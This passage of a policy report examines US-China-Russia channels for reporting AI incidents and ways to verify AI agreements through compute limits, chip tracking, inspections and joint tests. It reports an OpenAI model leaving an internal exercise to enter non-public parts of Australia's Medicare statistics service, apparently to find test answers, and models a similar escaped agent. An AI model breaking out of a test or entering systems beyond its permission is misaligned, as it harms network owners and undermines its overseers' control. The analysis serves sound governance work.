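Russia has no equally clear reporting duty for AI developers. Its law defines a computer incident broadly enough to include a failure without an attacker, so a hospital or bank would have to report it if an AI system brought down its critical network. A Russian laboratory whose agent damaged computers abroad would probably have no duty to report the damage under that law. China has a similar gap for models that a company has not offered to the public.

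A break-in that does little damage could fall below every jurisdiction's reporting threshold. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model in an internal exercise entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Nobody was hurt and no service stopped, so the event would not clearly have met California's definition. A foreign government that found traces of the break-in might still have suspected espionage.

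Al-Sayed is right that regulation would improve the channel, but calling it "pointless" without regulation overstates the case. Companies have reported some incidents voluntarily, and a victim's government could use the channel to ask whether the other side knew what was happening. The quickest improvement would be a domestic rule requiring developers to report any unauthorised entry into a foreign network within hours, even if they find no damage.

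### A first notice

The table considers a case in which an agent leaves a company's test and enters a health agency's statistics server in a rival country, much as happened in Australia. It sets out a possible first notice and what each government would probably do if the agent came from its own territory. These are guesses based on the three states' doctrines and laws, not their stated positions.

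| Field and example entry | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and status: found at 03:10 UTC, still active | Give | Give, perhaps late | Give, perhaps late |
| Intent: unauthorised, no state body involved | Give | Give | Give |
| Developer and model: a private company's unreleased model | Withhold the model's abilities | Withhold the company's name | Withhold any state links or foreign model underneath |
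| Systems reached: one server, with its network address | Give | Give | Give |
| Way in: a flaw in file-transfer software | Withhold if no repair exists | Withhold if no repair exists | Withhold if no repair exists |
| Apparent aim: finding answers to a test | Summarise, withhold transcripts | Withhold | Withhold |
| How to spot and stop it: account names, file traces | Give most | Give most | Give most |
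| Contact and next update: duty officer, in six hours | Give | Give, but the officer may not answer questions | Give |

All three would probably complete enough fields for the receiver to find the agent, cut it off and hold back from retaliating. They would leave blank the model's abilities and apparent aim, which safety researchers need most because they help to explain why it misbehaved. Such a channel could therefore reduce the risk of conflict without adding much to the understanding of loss of control.

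Chinese law adds an obstacle. Since 2021 it has required makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and it forbids sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. A Chinese company could not fill in the "way in" field and send it abroad on its own, so the government would have to decide what to release.

A government could also send a false notice to disguise a deliberate attack as an accident. The field on how to spot and stop the agent offers some protection, because a government that filled it in accurately would help its victim end the attack. If the details proved useless, the receiver would have good reason to doubt the rest of the notice.

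### The secrecy objection

The main objection to sharing incident reports is that a useful report exposes a weakness. If an AI agent got into a server through an unknown flaw, the report could show the other side how to do the same elsewhere. The people best able to judge a report often have the most reason to withhold it, because they work for intelligence services that may want to keep the flaw secret and use it. In Russia, the centre that collects incident reports belongs to the security service. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, examines unreleased AI models.

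A dispute over cryptography in December 2026 shows how strong this objection is. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies had promptly told the US government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

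The Trump administration asked the labs to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the labs paused. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, but did not announce a pause in their statement. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. The NSA is also considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and limits on what commercial users can do with AI in this field, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

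The secrecy extended to American companies. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had received a briefing but that "we can't give you all the details yet". *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes his advice to assume that anything protected by RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two methods that secure most web traffic and online banking, could be at risk. If Washington would not give its own companies the full details, it would be very unlikely to share them with Beijing.

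However, the labs had made a discovery, and nothing had escaped or crossed a border. The two governments could agree not to report discoveries of this kind through the channel. The problem could still arise if an agent one day used such a discovery in a break-in, but most cases would be unaffected.

The American government also managed to warn its rivals without revealing the method. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged an immediate move to post-quantum encryption and issued guidance for companies, which a bank in Shanghai can read as easily as one in New York. A notice about an agent could likewise explain how to close a security hole without revealing how the agent had found it. The comparison is weaker on speed. VandeHei traces the private talks between the labs and the administration back to the summer, and a warning about an active agent would be useless after a delay of months.

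The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser doubts that secrecy would last. Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the labs that quote her want to continue their research. Her argument is still good, because two American labs found weaknesses separately and the best Chinese models are only months behind theirs. The NSA may therefore not have the secret to itself for long.

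Once an AI agent has crossed a border, part of the secret is already out, because the other country has the agent on its own computers and may work out its method from the traces. If the country the agent came from stayed silent, it would protect only what the other country could not discover alone, and the other country might blame the break-in on a spy agency.

### What Chinese and American experts propose

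Some of the most specific proposals come from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University called for a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's automatic cyber defence might respond to suspicious activity, and that the other country's system might classify the response as an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option is valuable because officials will rarely know the cause in the first hour.

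Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. If both governments accepted this, any intrusion into those systems by an AI agent acting on its own would clearly be an incident to report. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposal.

Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, suggests a much smaller start in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Under his "selective sharing", officials would first discuss incidents that are already public and add more later. The Hugging Face break-in would be an obvious first case, since outside researchers have published an account of it. Discussing it would reveal no secrets and would show whether the two sides can describe an event in the same terms. It would be practice for an emergency, but it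 would not replace a warning system.

At the same event, Matt Sheehan hoped for a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He preferred standards and guidelines. He might accept a notice form, since it would not limit anyone's weapons or models.

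Godek and Elmgren offer the fullest design in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Technical officials and industry representatives would take part. Their model is the 1998 agreement under which the US and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular and the scope is narrow. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

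Bessent's agenda overlaps with these ideas. On 11 November he said he hoped to build a risk-notification channel with China and exchange views on how to test large models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University is less hopeful about ambitious steps. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), she says both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete with each other.

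The two governments would also have to decide which office answers the other's reports. In China, AI is a formal responsibility of the foreign ministry's arms control department, while in Washington several agencies share it and the Treasury has led the talks. None of these proposals covers Russia, but Washington could send Moscow the same form over the link between their nuclear centres.

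## Could a shared AI commitment be verified?

States could partly verify a limit on training very large AI models, because such training takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Outsiders would have much less to measure when checking promises about who makes a military decision, or about staying out of another country's politics. Most technical methods for checking AI commitments still need development. The methods that are ready rely heavily on foreign inspectors, whom Russia and China have admitted before, though on narrow terms.

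### What an outsider could observe

Suppose the three governments promised that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but not the software that advises the president or passes on the order. No nuclear power would let an inspector read that software, since an enemy could use the knowledge to disrupt a launch. Even if one did, the next update would make the inspection out of date. An officer's presence in the room would not show that he could still overrule the software. Governments could offer weaker evidence, such as published rules or a demonstration for visiting officers.

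Violations of a ban on autonomous "major" military action would leave more evidence, but only after the event. Wreckage can show that a drone had no link to an operator, as with Russia's V2U, but not whether an officer approved the target before launch. The only difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may also be a software setting. An army could log who approved each attack and show extracts to a rival in a crisis, but it could also falsify the log. The governments would first have to agree on what "major" means.

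A promise not to train models above an agreed scale without safety tests is much easier to check. Large training runs need buildings, chips, power and staff, and they produce records. Inspectors would have to establish how large a run was and whether the developer tested the resulting model.

A promise not to interfere in another state's information space would be hard to verify because the states have no agreed measure of interference, even though public posts and chatbot answers provide plenty of evidence. Counting fake accounts would miss a popular chatbot with a subtle bias. Judging content would require Washington, Moscow and Beijing to agree on which political statements are illegitimate. Inspectors from two countries could read the same posts and reach opposite conclusions, and they would still have to show that a government was behind the posts.

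### How large a hidden data centre could be

Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. This is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the project uses, and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100, a chip often used for comparison, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a well-run project might use 40%. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would complete 10²⁴ operations in three days, 10²⁵ in a month and 10²⁷ in about eight years.

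*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set an absolute limit on computation. These limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. The lowest comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous advances in AI.

Satellites can photograph data centres without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the images reliably reveal those drawing more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need. That many chips fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, but the site is recognisable because it needs cooling towers of a kind usually found on much larger buildings. A 1-megawatt site is harder to identify because its cooling units look like those on a supermarket or hospital, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. One program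 for recognising data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

Electricity records help a little to identify AI data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the records belong to utilities in the country under suspicion.

Tracking chips from the factory is more promising because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has identified hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the owners of roughly a million chips would remain unknown even after further tracing.

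Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. Their estimate rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. How much a hidden site matters depends on where an agreement limits the computation used to train a model. A secret site with 1,000 chips could complete 10²⁴ operations in a month but would need about 80 years for 10²⁷. One with 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁷ in under ten months. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that several small sites could train one model together. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model, so negotiators would have to lower the limit over time, and each reduction would make cheating harder to detect.

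### Counting and locating chips

An inspection begins with the owner supplying serial numbers and a plan of the racks. Inspectors then check a random sample of chips against them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible today, although they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Inspectors can also be fooled. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly conspired to smuggle servers to China, using non-working replicas with copied labels to stand in for the missing machines. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs. Video inspections cost less, but an owner could fake the pictures with AI.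 A newer idea is to demand at short notice that the owner send back randomly chosen chips.

A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of four milliseconds puts the chip within 400 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective but new, and of limited use while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Scher and Thiergart see the key as the weak point, because anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else.

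### The dispute over chip tracking

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to track the location of exported AI chips through inspections, company statements or location signals. The American industry association called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says prototypes already work on H100s. The basic method is probably feasible, but protecting the key from a hostile government is much harder.

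Chinese officials worry about what else the tracking software could do. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for chips to be tracked. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches, and the CAC published no proof.

The suspicion was still understandable. Reuters had reported that Foster also wanted to prevent chips without a valid licence from starting up. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a later draft of the Chip Security Act avoids mandatory kill switches and forbids features that disable a chip without due process. But a Chinese buyer would have to trust an American law and an American company's future software updates. Putin expressed the same fear when he warned about someone abroad pressing a button.

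Tracking chips would also help Washington enforce export controls that Beijing considers illegitimate. American officials have good reason to want it. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports a case of smuggling, though Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket". China might accept location checks in an agreement that bound both countries equally, but probably not as a condition of buying American chips.

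### Finding out what the chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six ways to check how a state uses its chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on whistleblowers, intelligence services and interviews with staff.

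Features inside chips could make them run only approved system software and record their work. A related technology, Confidential Computing, lets two parties feed encrypted data into a program they have both read, which reveals only the result they agreed to share. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, and both sides would have to trust the manufacturer. The United States would distrust Huawei's chips for much the same reasons that China distrusts Nvidia's.

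Devices outside the chip avoid some of this problem, because both governments could examine them before installation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's connection to the outside world, which would not require a processor that both sides trust. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one kind of secure add-on could be ready in under two years. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, reports in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the technical tools are still not ready to deploy.

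Inspecting training records would work like an audit. The developer declares its code, its data and the hours its chips worked, and keeps snapshots of the model from different stages of training. The inspectors pick a stretch between two snapshots, repeat that part of the training on computers both sides trust, and compare the results. They then add up the declared hours to see whether any are missing. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records account for 6.9 million, the missing 300,000 would be enough for about 4 × 10²³ operations. That is below the strictest proposed limit, but three such months would exceed it. A developer could cheat by writing code that fools the re-run, and the trusted computers do not yet exist.

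A simpler method relies on the fact that chips training a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while sending answers to users takes very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The chips could still serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the site but would not have to see the code.

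*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against relying mainly on methods that show only that chips are running permitted models. These methods suit a complete pause in training, but a rule that allows large training runs after safety tests also requires checking the training itself, which is technically harder.

Where monitoring fails, states could switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they are off. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls this a last resort because idle chips would earn no money. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they depend on someone being willing to talk, and an engineer who told foreigners about a secret project in Russia or China could face a treason charge.

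### Joint tests and parallel tests

In a joint test, both governments would examine the same model. The developer would first give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, so that the developer could not swap in a different model later. Then a secure computer would run the tests and release only the results. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a confidential evaluation of this kind with Anthropic and the software organisation OpenMined. Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of testing is immature, so inspectors might confirm that they had the right model and still misjudge how dangerous it was.

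Joint tests could also teach a rival how to build better models. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that even a few months' lead could matter, and that exchanges about risk management are less dangerous than technical cooperation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country strengthens its own safety work and shares selected information about threats and testing methods. Chinese institutions already run tests for deception and loss of control. Neither country would have to show foreigners its unreleased models, but each would have to trust the test results the other reported.

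China's open models reduce this problem. American government testers published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 without needing Beijing's consent. The two countries could run the same test on one of these models and compare scores. Chinese testers cannot do this with the leading American models, whose weights are secret, and neither side can do it with models the other has not released.

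### What Russia and China have let inspectors see

For all their distrust of foreign technology, both states have accepted foreign inspectors under treaties that set out what the inspectors may see.

Moscow has much more experience with bilateral inspections than Beijing. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed each side 18 inspections a year at nuclear bases. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design, much as an AI inspector might confirm a model's test results without seeing its weights. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, complaining that Western travel restrictions put its inspectors at a disadvantage, and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

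China has never let foreigners inspect its nuclear arsenal, but it accepts international inspectors at some civilian nuclear sites. It has also opened chemical plants to many inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A 1997 agreement with Russia and three Central Asian states provides for inspections of troops near their shared borders.

| Method | Foreign access needed | Closest precedent |
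|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | Soviet-American treaties from 1972 protected satellite monitoring |
| Counting chips on site | Inspectors in data centres | Russian missile bases, Chinese chemical plants |
| Location signals | No visits, but trust in the chip and its software | Both countries host stations that send data to the nuclear test-ban organisation |
| Outside devices and re-run training | Equipment that both sides have examined | An American X-ray scanner at Votkinsk |
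| Parallel safety tests | None | Both countries declare their relevant chemical activities every year |

The chemical treaty also shows the limits of inspections. In 2017 inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later someone used a Soviet-developed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The inspectors had checked the declared weapons properly, but their checks could not show whether others existed. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but none is known to have done so.

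*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the International Atomic Energy Agency's tools might suit AI. Nuclear inspectors wipe surfaces for traces of uranium, which can expose secret work long after it has ended. This method has no obvious equivalent for AI, because a training run leaves no comparable physical trace and its owner can erase the records.

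Russia might find visiting inspectors easier to accept than permanent American software in its chips, because it has allowed such visits before and could demand the same in return. China would probably prefer parallel tests. Data centres are less sensitive than nuclear bases, but they contain trade secrets and sometimes government data, so letting Americans in would take a good deal of persuasion.

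### Whether Russia has to take part

Russia matters little yet to a limit on training because its known computing capacity is small. Its amended AI strategy aims to raise the country's supercomputing capacity from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to one exaflop (10¹⁸ operations a second) by 2030. One exaflop equals roughly 1,000 to 15,000 H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Actual capacity may be higher, since the strategy's figure may not count private and military machines. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 advanced servers to Russia in five months. With eight chips each, those servers would hold almost 9,000 chips. The American rule of November 2026 also restricts foreign data centres that sell significant computing power to Russian companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

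China and the United States could therefore start without Russia, but its absence would matter more as the limit fell. A company could also move chips to Russia to escape inspection. To prevent this, Beijing would have to stop Chinese companies from supplying chips to Russia, its main diplomatic partner.

A nuclear promise without Russia would make little sense, since Russia has one of the two largest arsenals. A promise of non-interference in the information space would also make little sense without Russia, which has long campaigned for one.

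### Whether verification has to come first

People who want verification first can point to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The treaty had no inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues make verification central to their draft agreement because the parties do not trust each other. A government that stopped training large models while its rival continued in secret could fall behind permanently.

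Others think a promise can be useful even if nobody can check it. In 1994 Russia agreed with the United States, and separately with China, not to aim nuclear missiles at each other. China and the United States did the same in 1998. Nobody could verify these promises, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. But the United States set its missiles to fall in the ocean by default, so an accidental launch of one would have been less disastrous whether or not Russia and China kept their word.

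It is therefore more useful to ask who loses if the other side cheats than whether outsiders can check. A country that keeps humans in charge of nuclear decisions lowers its own risk of acting on a false alarm, even if its rival does not. But a country that keeps a training limit is worse off if its rival breaks it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is nevertheless the rational choice for both countries. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that outsiders could verify and audit the restraints. The first claim depends heavily on the second, since restraint is much less attractive to a government that cannot tell whether its rival is complying.

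Waiting for perfect tools could also mean waiting for years. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Amodo works on such tools and has an interest in the outcome. Five days after the Shenzhen summit, a group of Chinese and Western scholars published a paper on what the two countries could check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls for research on methods that both countries can trust. Neither government would have to accept a limit before joint research began, and engineers who had tested a device together would have less reason to suspect a backdoor in it.

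An unverified promise by governments not to interfere in each other's information space could do more harm than good. They already accuse each other of interference, and would then accuse each other of breaking the promise, with no agreed way to settle the dispute.
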